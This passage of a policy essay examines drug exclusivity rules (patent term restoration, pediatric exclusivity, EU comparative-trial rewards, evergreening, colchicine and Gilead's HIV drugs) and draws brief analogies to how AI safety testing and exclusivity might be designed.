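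In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of an extra year. They tracked when companies won approval for additional uses of 990 drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014. A company can patent a new use of an old drug, but once generics are on sale, doctors can prescribe the cheap copy for that use, and the company would have to sue patients or their doctors to stop them. Metformin, a diabetes drug, has had generics in the United States since 2002. Researchers later found signs that it might prevent or treat cancer, but no company would pay for a proper trial, and the question is still open.

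Companies won approval for 511 new uses of the 990 drugs, all but 23 of them before exclusivity ended. The yearly chance of a new use peaked at 7 percent ten years before the end of exclusivity, then fell steadily to almost nothing. Companies do not seem to have stopped because they had run out of ideas or had already hurried all the good ones through. In the year exclusivity ended, approvals involving pills that combine the drug with another one more than doubled. The FDA treats such a pill as a separate product, so generics of the original cannot replace it. Publicly funded scientists also kept publishing about the old drugs at the same rate, while privately funded papers became rarer.

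Budish, Durvasula and colleagues estimated the effect of longer protection by comparing drugs that reached the market with different amounts of time left on their earliest patent. The top tenth had at least 15 years left, and the bottom tenth had five or less. Each extra year was associated with 0.02 more new uses per drug, 3.8 percent more than the average of about half a use. At that rate, 50 additional years of exclusivity, in total across drugs, would lead to one more use.

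The estimate depends on drugs with slow first trials having as much potential for new uses as other drugs, which may not be true. The other possible uses of a drug for a slow-progressing disease may also be in slow-progressing diseases, and companies would avoid testing those however long the patent lasted. In that case, the true effect of protection would be even smaller. On the other hand, companies could respond more strongly to protection when deciding whether to develop an entirely new drug. A new use is a modest improvement to a product already on sale, and another trial can reveal side effects that damage existing sales.

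The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 may eventually provide a cleaner comparison. It lets Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some top-selling drugs. The lower price can take effect about nine years after approval for a pill and 13 years for a biologic. A company that could treat the same disease either way can choose the biologic and get four more years before a negotiated price applies, and the act didn't change the evidence the FDA requires. The Congressional Budget Office forecast in 2022 that the act as a whole would prevent about 13 of 1,300 new drugs over 30 years, or 1%, but that figure doesn't separate pills from biologics. It is too early to check the forecast against approvals, because a drug that entered human trials just after the act passed will, with average timings, reach the market around 2030. Investment responds sooner, but interest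 rates rose sharply in the same year, and higher rates also make distant profits less attractive.

### The penalty for going first

A company can also lose time because the regulator has never seen a product like its. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34 percent longer than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that a delay of this length adds more than 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for early movers.

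Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, so the difficulty of assessing new technology doesn't seem to explain the delay. Approval times fell markedly once the FDA had published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. The FDA's uncertainty about its own requirements seems to have delayed the pioneer, and competitors then benefited when those requirements became clearer. Small firms, which are least able to withstand a delay, were less likely to go first.

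Restoring the lost months would compensate the pioneer after the delay. Guidelines would shorten the delay for whichever company came first, including one too short of money to wait for sales far in the future. The developer of the first AI model with a new dangerous ability could face a similar delay, because evaluators would have to work out what to test before the model could be released.

### Longer protection or faster tests

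Longer protection has a reasonable theoretical case. In the model of Budish, Roin and Williams, starting protection at the first sale removes the part of the distortion that comes from patents. Under some further assumptions, the best rule would give drugs with longer lags more protection after approval, whereas the present system gives them less. One reason is that companies pursue slow projects only if they are unusually valuable, so the slow projects at the margin are the ones most worth encouraging. Another is that the higher prices that pay for them come further in the future. Budish, Roin and Williams consider patent term restoration helpful but insufficient. They suggest that FDA exclusivity starting at approval, like the 12 years for biologics, would be simpler than rewriting patent law.

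The same reasoning applies to any exclusivity Congress might design for AI models. If the period began when training ended, each week of testing would shorten it, and developers would have a reason to prefer models that evaluators could clear quickly. Starting the period at release would avoid this.

But longer protection also gives companies extra profit on drugs they would have developed anyway. Hemphill and Sampat calculate that delaying generic competition by one year for a drug with $1 billion in annual sales transfers more than $300 million from buyers to its maker. If all 50 extra years of protection that yield one additional use went to drugs of that size, buyers would pay about $16 billion for that use. Most drugs sell far less, and the calculation ignores any entirely new drugs that longer protection would encourage. It still suggests that extending protection for every product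 is an expensive way to get more tests.

The extra years of protection also come at the end of the protected period, when a company values them least. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of profit earned 25 years after the decision to start trials is worth about nine cents at the time of that decision. For a drug that takes a long time to test, almost all the profit from added protection comes about that late.

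Faster testing brings a drug's profits forward, so it encourages investment by impatient companies as well as by those worried about their patents. Patients get the drug sooner, and nobody has to pay monopoly prices for longer. Comparing blood cancers with other cancers, Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that cutting the lag by one year raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. This is well above the 3.8 percent for an extra year of exclusivity, although the first figure is for cancer trials and the second is for new uses of existing drugs. Part of the difference is expected, because a company whose trial ends a year early gets its money sooner and usually keeps more of its patent too.

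All this assumes that the faster test is valid. Blood levels of a protein called PSA tend to rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but PSA does not drive the disease, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. A company allowed to rely on such a measure would do more research and win more approvals without helping patients. AI benchmarks carry the same risk. A score for hacking skill is a surrogate for the damage a model might do after release, and a quick benchmark that predicted that damage poorly would speed up releases without making them safer.

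Since 1992 the FDA has dealt with the uncertainty by granting accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases, based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials, and the agency can withdraw the drug if they fail. Patients get access earlier, but some of the drugs turn out not to work.

Someone also has to show that a surrogate is valid, which can take decades. The Framingham Heart Study, a federal project that tracked people's health over many years, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm this, and the FDA accepted both as surrogates. Almost all the companies that developed beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors and statins won approval by showing that their drugs lowered one or the other, without waiting to count heart attacks. Age-adjusted deaths from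 heart disease in the United States have halved since 1968, partly because of these drugs. No single company would have had much reason to pay for the original research, since its competitors could have used the results for free.

On this evidence, paying to find and validate faster tests is a better first choice than extending exclusivity. The blood cancer record is especially persuasive because survival improved along with the number of trials. The studies of lost patents and new uses show that longer protection does bring some additional research, and it may be more practical where no trustworthy surrogate exists. Early Alzheimer's disease lacked one in 2013, when two FDA officials raised the possibility of accepting new surrogates for it and the editorial board of the *New York Times* sharply criticized the idea. A company working on such a disease has to run the long trial, but exclusivity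 that starts at approval doesn't shrink during the trial.

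## Extra months of exclusivity as payment for drug tests

In the 1990s, American doctors often had to guess how a drug tested on adults would work in a child. Only about a quarter of approved drugs had enough data for the FDA to approve instructions on children's doses, safety or benefit (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007, *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*). Companies had little reason to test their drugs on children, because doctors could already prescribe the drugs to them and most drugs had few child patients. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to run more of these trials, with little effect. Congress then created a reward called pediatric exclusivity. Since 1997, a company that tests its drug on children as the FDA asks has received six more months of protection from generics.

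Patent term restoration makes up for patent time lost to compulsory trials. Pediatric exclusivity rewards trials that a company may refuse to run, so it is the closest thing in drug law to a test of whether extra months can get companies to produce evidence. Since 2003, Congress has also let the FDA require some pediatric studies without offering anything in return.

### How the offer works

The FDA makes the offer in a written request, which specifies the disease, the number of studies, the number of children and the design of the trials. Companies usually start the process by sending the agency a proposal. By the end of August 2010 they had sent 610, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. The FDA had issued 394 requests, only 74 of them without a proposal, and had granted the exclusivity for 173 drugs.

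Once the company has met the terms of the request, the FDA adds six months to the patents and regulatory exclusivity on all of the company's products with the same active ingredient. A company can test a syrup on children and get six more months without competition for the tablets that adults take. Most of the reward usually comes from sales to adults, and its size depends little on how many children need the drug. The offer is worth nothing if the patents and exclusivity have already expired.

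The company gets the six months whatever the trials show. Unfavourable results are useful too, since doctors need to know which drugs don't work. Li and colleagues describe a drug for depression and anxiety that went through eight pediatric trials. The trials did not show that it helped children, and its label gained the FDA's most prominent kind of warning, about suicidal behaviour. Another drug, for a disease that causes brittle bones, did not reduce children's pain or fractures. If Congress had rewarded only favourable results, companies would have had a reason to avoid trials like these. An AI law that rewarded developers only when a model passed its safety tests would likewise give developers a reason to look less hard for dangerous behaviour.

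Even so, some companies turn the offer down. A new trial can reveal an unknown side effect and hurt sales to adults, which are usually worth far more than sales for children.

### What six months are worth

Li and colleagues estimated the profit on nine drugs whose pediatric data reached the FDA between 2002 and 2004. They chose one drug from each of nine areas of medicine and priced the trials with the help of industry databases. To estimate what the company gained, they took the drug's annual sales and assumed a 10 percent discount to insurers, a 50 percent margin after production and marketing costs, and a 30 percent tax rate. Before adjusting for the date of the payments, the gain from six months is

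annual sales × ½ × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7,

or about $16 million for every $100 million of annual sales.

The median cost of answering a written request was $12.3 million, or about $10 million after tax, and the median net return was $134 million. Net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. The company with the largest gain spent $6.9 million after tax on trials and brought in $515 million. The company with the largest loss spent about twice as much, $13.2 million, and brought in $4.3 million.

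These returns are probably higher than usual. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 22 percent of all the drugs submitted in those years. The cost estimates also leave out animal studies and the development of a liquid version for children. The formula counts all sales during the six months as a gain, even though the original drug would have kept some of its customers after generics arrived.

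By the formula, a drug with median trial costs needs about $66 million in annual sales for six months of exclusivity to pay for the trials. If it would have kept 45 percent of its sales anyway, it needs about $120 million. Li and colleagues calculated that if Congress halved the reward to three months, the median net return would fall to $64 million, still several times the cost of the trials, but the company that lost money would lose more. A shorter period would save buyers a lot on the best-selling drugs but discourage trials of the drugs that sell least.

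Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied a much larger group of 54 drugs that earned the exclusivity between 2007 and 2012, based on 141 trials with 20,240 children. According to Brennan's summary in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (2018), the trials cost companies $4.9 billion in total, with a median of $36.4 million per trial.

The median is almost certainly per drug, not per trial. According to the study's abstract, carried by Cancer.fr, the middle half of the costs fell between $16.6 million and $100.6 million. If these were costs per trial, the most expensive quarter of the 141 trials would have cost at least $3.5 billion, the next quarter at least $1.3 billion and the third at least $0.6 billion. That comes to $5.4 billion, more than the reported total. The figures fit 54 drugs, provided that the total and the median measure the same kind of cost. Sarpatwari,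 Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, found similar costs for four cancer drugs, averaging $13 million per trial and $39 million per drug.

Sinha and colleagues found a median net return of $176 million for the 48 drugs with financial data. The median ratio of net return to cost was 680 percent, and a quarter of the drugs returned 1,270 percent or more. Most of this looks like rent, since few companies would run a trial only if they got back almost eight times their money. However, a quarter of the drugs returned 80 percent or less, which is a modest reward for a company that risks finding a new side effect.

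In exchange, 29 of the 54 drugs were approved for a wider range of ages, three were approved for a new disease and 16 gained new safety information. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the programme had produced important information at a high price, and that the government should consider paying for such trials directly.

The FDA doesn't have to compare that price with the cost of the trials. Love, Ress and Cassedy (2023), who write for a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, complain in *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost* that the agency publishes no estimate of either. They cite Genvoya, the HIV drug whose patent extension was worth billions to Gilead. The FDA asked for a small study, with a minimum of 40 children. Medicare and Medicaid, which insures poorer Americans, together spent $1.36 billion on the drug in 2021. That sum overstates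 what the study cost the public, because it covers a full year rather than just the extra months of exclusivity, and the programs would still have spent something if generics had been on sale.

### A requirement without a reward

The FDA first tried to compel pediatric studies through a 1998 regulation. A federal court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had not given the agency that power, and Congress granted it the next year in the Pediatric Research Equity Act. When a company seeks approval for a new drug, the FDA can now require it to study the drug in children, usually those with the disease the drug is meant to treat. The agency can waive the requirement, for example if the drug is unlikely to help children, and it often defers the studies until after it has approved the drug for adults.

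*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed these deferred studies. Of 552 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023, it required companies to study 179 in children after approval. Excluding 13 drugs that companies later discontinued left 166 drugs and 338 studies. By the end of 2024, 222 of the studies were due, and companies had finished only 24.3 percent of those by the original deadline.

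The FDA extended the deadline for more than half of these studies, by 2.9 years on average. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92.0 percent of the studies but had finished 59.5 percent. Only 52.8 percent of the drugs had any information from the required studies on their label by then. When a label changed, it took an average of 5.7 years to add an approval for children and 8.3 years to add a finding that the drug was unsafe or did not help them.

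McGonigle and colleagues used public records, which do not explain the delays. Some probably had innocent causes, such as trouble finding enough children with a rare disease. But a company with a deferred study is already selling its drug to adults, and the FDA has few ways to punish it for finishing late. By 2023 the agency had granted more than 700 extensions.

These figures don't represent testing requirements in general, since companies do finish the adult trials, which they must complete before they can sell the drug. A legislator drafting a law on AI testing could take this difference as a warning against deferral. If a developer may release a model first and complete the tests later, regulators can no longer enforce the law by the simplest means, which is to block the release until the tests are done.

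### Europe's mandatory plan with a reward

The European Union both requires companies to test medicines in children and rewards them for it, so its system is the closest match to what AI developers might ask for. Under a 2006 regulation, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must agree on a pediatric investigation plan with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), unless the agency waives the requirement. The agency can also defer the trials, as the FDA can. A company that completes the plan gets six more months on its supplementary protection certificate, even if the trials show that the medicine does not work in children.

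In the earlier example of two drugs with six and ten years of testing, the European certificates gave 15 and 12 years of protection after approval. The pediatric reward would extend these to 15.5 and 12.5 years. The reward is six months whether the plan has one small study or several large ones.

The company has to carry out the plan anyway, so the reward does little to explain why the trials happen, but it may help get them done on time. To get the extra months, the company must complete the plan in time to apply at least two years before the certificate expires, so it can lose half a year of sales if a study is late. The American requirement has no comparable deadline. However, a company whose medicine has no certificate gets no extra months, although it has the same duty.

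American companies sometimes get a similar deal. Between September 2007 and June 2010, they completed 71 pediatric studies that were both required and eligible for the reward, so a company could earn six months of exclusivity for work that the FDA could have required without it. The reward is most doubtful in these cases, unless the FDA's written request led to a larger or faster study than the requirement alone would have produced.

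The European Parliament approved a reform of the EU's rules on November 25, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, lobbied for several of the changes.

The reform will let the EMA require studies in a childhood disease that differs from the adult disease the company is working on, if the drug's mechanism of action is relevant to both. In Pharmaceutical Online's *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws*, a lawyer who advises the industry warns that this could outweigh a change that companies welcome, which lets them develop a pediatric plan in stages. Until now, makers of drugs for rare diseases could earn two extra years of exclusivity for completing a plan, but they will now get the same six months on the certificate as everyone else, according to HSF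 Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026), a law firm's summary of the reform. European legislators evidently thought a quarter of the old reward would be enough when the trials are compulsory.

### An extra year for comparative trials

The same reform uses exclusivity to influence how companies test drugs on adults. A company can often win approval by showing that its drug works better than a placebo. Doctors and insurers would rather know whether it works better than the treatment patients already receive, but a company that runs such a trial risks showing that its expensive new drug is no improvement.

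At present, a new medicine in the EU gets eight years of data protection and then two years in which generics may win approval but not go on sale. The reform cuts the second period to one year. A medicine with a new active substance can get the other year back if its maker meets two of three conditions, as the Council of the EU's *‘Pharma package’* (2025) announced:

- The trials compare the drug with a relevant existing treatment, in line with the EMA's scientific advice.
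- The company applies for approval in the EU first, or within 90 days of its first application elsewhere.
- The company runs its trials of effectiveness in more than one EU country.

In the text that the Council of the EU published in March, a company can rely on the second and third conditions alone only if it justifies why a comparative trial is impossible or inappropriate. The Commission had originally proposed six months for a comparative trial alone. The final version grants twelve months but also requires the company to do something else for Europe.

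Companies can also get the year by showing that the drug meets an unmet medical need. They can get it only once, so a company that qualifies this way generally gains no extra exclusivity from a comparative trial. Regulators may have the least evidence about these drugs, though for some there is no good treatment to compare them with. Companies can get a further year if the drug is later approved for a new disease and brings a significant benefit over existing therapies.

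The EU has made this incentive cheap for buyers by cutting automatic protection from ten years to nine and restoring the tenth year for companies that meet the conditions. American pediatric exclusivity instead adds six months to whatever protection the drug already had. Congress could not easily copy the European method for AI, because frontier models have no standard period of exclusivity from which to take a year.

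Nobody will know for a long time whether the incentive works. Applications submitted before the new rules apply will stay under the old ones. A drug approved in 2030 would begin its extra year in 2039, and its maker would have had to design the trials in the 2020s. Trials that compare a drug with another working drug tend to need more patients than trials against a placebo, because the difference in effect is usually smaller. For a drug with modest expected sales, a tenth year of exclusivity may not cover the added cost.

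### Colchicine, an old drug with a new trial

A reward for testing can do the most damage when the product is already in wide use. People have taken colchicine for gout, a painful form of arthritis, for centuries. Several American manufacturers sold it for about nine cents a pill, according to HCPLive's *Gout drug cost increase slows doctors prescription rates*. The FDA had never approved it on its own for gout, and in the 2000s the agency began an initiative to bring such drugs into the normal approval process.

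One manufacturer, URL Pharma, accepted the invitation and ran a one-week trial with 185 people, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine approval took huge toll CMS*. The trial compared a low dose of 1.8 milligrams over one hour with a high dose of 4.8 milligrams over six hours and with a placebo. Ullman (2010) explains in *Colcrys Approval Triggers Questions* that the trial showed the low dose was a better treatment than the old practice of increasing the dose until the patient felt ill. The finding was useful because the lower dose spares patients side effects, but many rheumatologists did not think it justified the price increase.

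In 2009 the FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, and gave it three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks. The agency then ordered the unapproved versions off the market. Together these steps created a monopoly. Exclusivity alone would not have done so, because the other manufacturers had been selling their pills without approval. The price Medicaid paid per pill, after adjusting for inflation and rebates, soon rose from 24 cents in 2008 to $4.20. By 2015, three years after the exclusivity should have ended, it was $4.66. Medicaid's spending on colchicine rose by 2,833 percent.

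The price stayed high partly because Colcrys also had patents that last until 2029, according to Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020). Critics would call this evergreening. The FDA had approved more than six independent generics by 2020, but they had not brought the price back down to its earlier level.

Patients seem to have suffered as well. Ly and colleagues studied people with gout who had employer insurance between 2007 and 2019. Solomon (2023), in *Colchicine Price Increase Tied to Poorer Gout Control Over a Decade*, reports their findings that the price rose 15.9-fold, people used less colchicine and their gout was less well controlled for a decade. Several causes could explain an association over so many years, but a steep price rise is a plausible reason for patients to take less of a drug.

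Colchicine was an extreme case. Other drugs in the initiative had smaller price rises, and their makers also contributed less evidence. Most companies won approval with reviews of existing literature and proof that their product was equivalent to an older one, according to a government report described in The Rheumatologist. The government cited this, higher prices and shortages when it decided in November 2020 to end the initiative, but the next administration withdrew that decision.

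The nearest equivalent in AI would be an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Many companies may offer the same model to customers. If one of them paid for a safety evaluation and received the sole right to sell the model, it could raise the price without building anything. The public would learn whatever the evaluation revealed, which might be valuable, but would lose the competition that had kept the model's price low.

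### Number, timing and quality of the tests

The requirement has produced more pediatric evidence in the United States than the reward. Between 1998 and 2016, the FDA recorded 657 pediatric changes to drug labels. It attributed 340 of them to the Pediatric Research Equity Act alone, 174 to the reward alone and 86 to both. Another 49 came from the 1998 regulation that the court struck down. The ratio was higher among studies that companies completed between September 2007 and June 2010, with 151 under the requirement alone and 51 under the reward alone.

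These counts don't show which law is better designed. The requirement applies automatically to many new drugs, while the reward depends on a company's consent. The requirement also generally covers only the disease for which the company is seeking approval. New cancer drugs are an exception, because the RACE for Children Act, in force since August 2020, lets the FDA require a study in a different, childhood cancer if the drug's molecular target is relevant to it. With a written request, the FDA can ask for studies of other diseases for any kind of drug, including drugs that have been on sale for years. A study of an old cancer drug in a childhood cancer may matter more than several minor changes to the labels of allergy medicines. But the counts do show that companies also test drugs on children without receiving exclusivity for it.

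The reward does not encourage companies to test early. The six months are added at the end of a drug's protection, so a company gets the same extension whether it finishes its trials in year 3 or year 12, and waiting lets it postpone their cost. The four cancer drugs that Sarpatwari and colleagues studied show how late the evidence can arrive.

| Drug | Years from approval to pediatric exclusivity | Estimated revenue from the six months | Approved for children as a result |
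|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 13.0 | $65 million | No |
| Dasatinib | 12.3 | $389 million | Yes |
| Eribulin | 11.7 | $42 million | No |
| Ruxolitinib | 11.2 | $741 million | No |

Children with cancer might have been treated with these drugs for a decade before the trials were complete. Four drugs are too few to measure the typical delay, and all four went through a public trial network that works on difficult childhood cancers. Evidence has also come slowly under the requirement. Labels took an average of 5.7 or 8.3 years to change, depending on the result, and these averages leave out the many drugs whose labels had not changed.

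Studies done under the reward and under the requirement were similar in quality. An FDA database covers 397 pediatric studies that led to label changes between 2007 and 2012. About 61 percent of the studies under the reward alone measured whether the drug worked, compared with 65 percent of those under the requirement alone. Across both laws, more than 40 percent of the studies had no comparison group. Among the studies that measured whether the drug worked, a quarter had none.

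The studies were also small, with a median of 107 patients. Suppose a side effect normally occurs in one patient in 100. A trial with 107 patients, half of them taking the drug, has about an 11 percent chance of detecting that the drug doubles the risk. Even if the drug multiplied the risk by ten, the trial would miss the increase about a third of the time. Larger trials aren't always possible for rare diseases, but parents who read that the FDA has approved a drug for children may assume the evidence is stronger than this.

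Earlier results from the reward programme were mixed too. Only 36 percent of studies led to significant new information on dosing or safety, according to Pink Sheet's *Pediatric Exclusivity*. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid tested government approved* reports that Benjamin and colleagues found researchers had published just 45 percent of the 253 studies submitted between 1998 and 2004. Companies received their six months of exclusivity whether or not doctors could read the full results.

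Neither American law gives a company a greater reward for a larger or better controlled study. Once the company has satisfied the written request, further work does not extend its exclusivity. The quality of the evidence therefore depends on what the FDA asks for and what it will accept. The EU's new rule does reward one feature of good design, by giving a year of protection for comparative trials, but the EMA will still have to judge whether the company chose a fair comparison.

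For AI, this record supports a testing requirement that developers must meet before release, with exclusivity offered, if at all, only for tests the government has no power to require. This approach would also place much of the burden on evaluators, who would have to draft the equivalent of a good written request for a technology whose dangers they are still learning to measure.

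## How drug companies lengthen their exclusivity

*Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* (Durvasula and Ouellette, 2026) describes an arms race in which companies collect far more patents on each drug than they used to, and generic firms challenge them in court far more often. It uses two drugs to illustrate the change. The FDA approved the asthma drug Singulair in 1998. Its maker had one patent on it, and the agency approved the first generic on the day that patent expired in 2012. The FDA approved Esbriet, a drug for lung scarring, in 2014. Its maker eventually held 20 patents, which on paper would have kept generics off the market for nearly 19 years, but the first generic went on sale after eight.

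Congress sets the amount of patent term restoration and pediatric exclusivity. Companies can extend their exclusivity further with later patents, new versions of a drug and deals with generic firms. Critics call this evergreening, while the industry prefers "life-cycle management". If it works, the time Congress grants for testing is only part of a company's total exclusivity, and that total may have little to do with how much testing the company did.

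### Secondary patents and the automatic stay

On average, a company applies for the patent on a drug's active ingredient 12 years before approval and for the secondary patents seven years before, according to Hemphill and Sampat. The secondary patents therefore expire about five years after the active-ingredient patent, not counting extensions. For one drug in ten, the company applies for at least one patent after the FDA has approved the drug.

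Many secondary patents are weak, because a new formulation or use may be too obvious to deserve a patent and examiners have little time to check. Even a weak patent can delay a generic, though, because of how the Hatch-Waxman Act handles disputes. The company first lists its patents in the Orange Book, which the FDA publishes without checking whether the patents apply to the drug. If AI developers could declare their own protected rights in the same way, they too would be tempted to list ones that don't apply.

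A generic firm that wants to start selling before a listed patent expires must certify that the patent is invalid, unenforceable or not infringed by its product, and it must notify the brand-name company. If that company sues in time, the FDA has to withhold approval for up to 30 months, unless the generic firm wins in court sooner. This automatic stay applies even if the brand-name company should never have listed the patent.

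A full stay on a drug with $1 billion in annual sales could be worth about $800 million to its maker if nothing else was keeping generics off the market, based on Hemphill and Sampat's estimate of what delay costs buyers. Taking a patent case of this kind through trial and appeal costs each side about $6.1 million, according to a survey of patent lawyers that Durvasula and Ouellette cite.

A company that loses the case pays nothing for the delay it caused. Hemphill and Sampat suggest that it should pay, and point to Australia, where a company that blocks a generic without a reasonable basis may have to compensate its competitors and the government.

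### The reward for the first challenger

Without some reward, few generic firms would pay to challenge patents in court. If one firm spends millions to overturn a patent, every other generic firm can enter the market too, and the price soon falls so far that the winner may not recover its costs. The Hatch-Waxman Act therefore gives the first generic firm to challenge a patent 180 days in which the FDA will not approve other generics.

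Hemphill and Sampat assume that a generic takes 80 percent of the market in its first year and sells at a 40 percent discount. For a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, the first challenger would sell about $240 million in 180 days. This is many times what the lawsuit costs, so a challenge can make sense even if the firm expects to lose.

Generic firms responded by challenging patents on more drugs, from about 21 percent of those approved between 1985 and 1987 to nearly 80 percent of those approved between 2005 and 2010. They file many challenges exactly four years after approval, as soon as the law allows.

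In cases that went to judgment, the original companies won 92 percent of the time on primary patents, those on the active ingredient, but only 32 percent of the time on secondary ones. Many disputes settle, so the decided cases may not be typical, but Hemphill and Sampat found the same pattern in an earlier period when settlements were less common. Courts seem to remove many weak patents and leave most strong ones in place.

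Some economists complain that generic firms file patent challenges speculatively, hoping for a large payoff, and that this weakens the incentive to develop new drugs. Best-selling drugs do attract more challenges, but they also have more secondary patents, so generic firms aren't choosing targets by sales alone.

### Payments to delay generics

The original company can pay the first challenger to drop its case. On the same assumptions, a generic costs the original company $800 million in annual sales but brings the generic firm only $480 million, because the generic sells at a lower price. Ignoring production costs, the company could pay its challenger $500 million a year to stay off the market, and both would be better off, while buyers would keep paying the full price.

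Patent holders paid competitors to stay out of their markets long before drug companies did. In 1879 Bell Telephone settled a patent suit by paying Western Union to stay out of the telephone business for more than a decade. In the drug market, the 180-day reward for the first challenger makes such deals easier. Later challengers have less to gain and the first can delay them, so a drug company may need to pay only one firm.

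The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* in 2013 that a large, unexplained payment to a generic firm to delay its drug can violate antitrust law. Companies have since looked for less obvious ways to pay. They may overpay the generic firm for a service, forgive a debt, or promise not to sell a cheap version of their own drug during the generic firm's 180 days of exclusivity. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors, cites an estimate that delay payments add $3.5 billion a year to drug costs, but that figure is at least a decade old and may not reflect companies' behavior since the ruling.

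### New versions and rare diseases

Companies can also move patients to a new version of a drug before the generic of the old one arrives, which lawyers call product hopping. In most states a pharmacist may fill a prescription with an equivalent generic, but by then few prescriptions for the old version are left to fill.

The new version may be a slow-release tablet or a purified form of the same molecule. The antidepressant citalopram, for example, is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and its successor escitalopram contains only one of them. *Impact of evergreening on patients and health insurance* acknowledges companies' argument that such changes help patients, for instance by making a medicine easier to take regularly. But *Patented Drug Extension Strategies on Healthcare Spending*, by Vernaz and colleagues, analysed pharmacy bills from a Swiss canton and found that new versions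 had kept their market share and raised total health costs.

*Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs* followed 206 drugs that the FDA approved as tablets or capsules between 1995 and 2010. A third had at least one new formulation by the end of 2021. Best-selling drugs were four times as likely as others to get one, and new formulations became much rarer once the FDA had approved a generic. The timing alone is weak evidence that companies reformulate drugs to extend exclusivity, since they also stop looking for valuable new uses after a generic is approved. Stronger evidence is that most measures of a drug's medical value, other than whether it had won accelerated approval, were unrelated to whether it got a new formulation.

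Companies can also extend their exclusivity by getting drugs approved for rare diseases. A drug for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans gets seven years of exclusivity for that disease. A company can get several of these periods by winning approval for one rare disease after another, or for a small group of patients within a more common disease, such as those with a particular genetic mutation.

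The FDA can still approve generics for the drug's other uses, and pharmacists might also dispense them to patients with the rare disease. The tactic therefore works best for a drug with no other large market.

### Gilead's older and newer HIV drugs

Drug companies are sometimes accused of releasing a new version too late. Gilead's older HIV medicines, such as Viread and Truvada, contain tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF). Its newer ones, including Genvoya and Biktarvy, contain tenofovir alafenamide (TAF), which has fewer side effects on the kidneys and bones. Knobbe Martens' *No Duty to Innovate* (2026) reports that patients sued Gilead, alleging that it had held back the TAF drugs to maximize profits from the older ones. The patients said they would have switched to the TAF drugs if they could.

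A company that did this could profit from both drugs, by selling the old one under patent and then launching the new one in time to move patients to it before generics of the old drug arrived. Patent term restoration might add to the gain. If the company paused after human trials had begun, the pause would count as testing time, and the company would get half of it back as extra patent term unless someone proved a lack of diligence.

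Morten petitioned against the Genvoya extension, worth an estimated $10 billion, on the grounds that Gilead had withheld relevant information from the USPTO, rather than on a lack of diligence. The USPTO rejected the petition in February 2020.

The patients' lawsuit lasted much longer. They conceded that the older drugs were not defective and that Gilead had adequately disclosed the side effects, according to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026). In January 2024, an appeal court allowed their negligence claims to proceed. On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–1, ending thousands of claims, as Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules* reported. The court held that the maker of a non-defective drug owes its users no duty of care when deciding whether and when to sell an allegedly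 safer one.

The court relied heavily on the fact that TAF had not yet completed large trials or won FDA approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026). The court therefore did not need to decide whether Gilead had delayed the drug for profit. A ruling for the patients would also have had drawbacks, since companies abandon many compounds and can rarely tell early on which would have been safer. But the decision leaves a company in California free to time a safer drug around its patents, and federal law may then reward it with an extension.

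### Protection on paper and in practice

These tactics have made patent protection look much longer than it is. In Hemphill and Sampat's data, the median number of patents per drug rose from one for drugs approved between 1985 and 1987 to seven for those approved between 2012 and 2014. They also found that, for drugs whose first generic won approval between 2000 and 2023, the nominal patent term averaged 17.5 years, measured from the drug's approval to the expiry of its last listed patent. The effective market life, from the drug's approval to the first generic, averaged 13.0 years.

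Effective market life has generally stayed between 12 and 14 years since 2000, despite the added patents. When the first generic won approval, 65 percent of secondary patents were still in force, compared with 24 percent of primary ones. The best-selling drugs had the most patents and the longest nominal protection, yet they faced generics sooner than other drugs did.

Individual drugs differ widely from the averages. Of the 780 drugs that Durvasula and Ouellette studied, 60 had more than 20 years without generic competition and 121 had less than seven. Both pairs of researchers also measure up to the date the FDA approved a generic, which can be well before anyone can buy it. The FDA approved the first generic of Esbriet in 2019, three years before one went on sale. Effective market life also doesn't capture product hopping, which takes customers away from the first generic without changing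 its date.

Protection might have become shorter without the extra patents, so a stable average doesn't show that they achieve nothing. Comparing drugs with many and few patents wouldn't isolate the patents' effect, because valuable drugs attract both more patents and earlier challenges. Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, instead compared drugs whose applications happened to reach lenient or strict patent examiners, since some examiners grant far more applications than others. She assumes that an examiner's leniency affects generic competition only through the patents granted.

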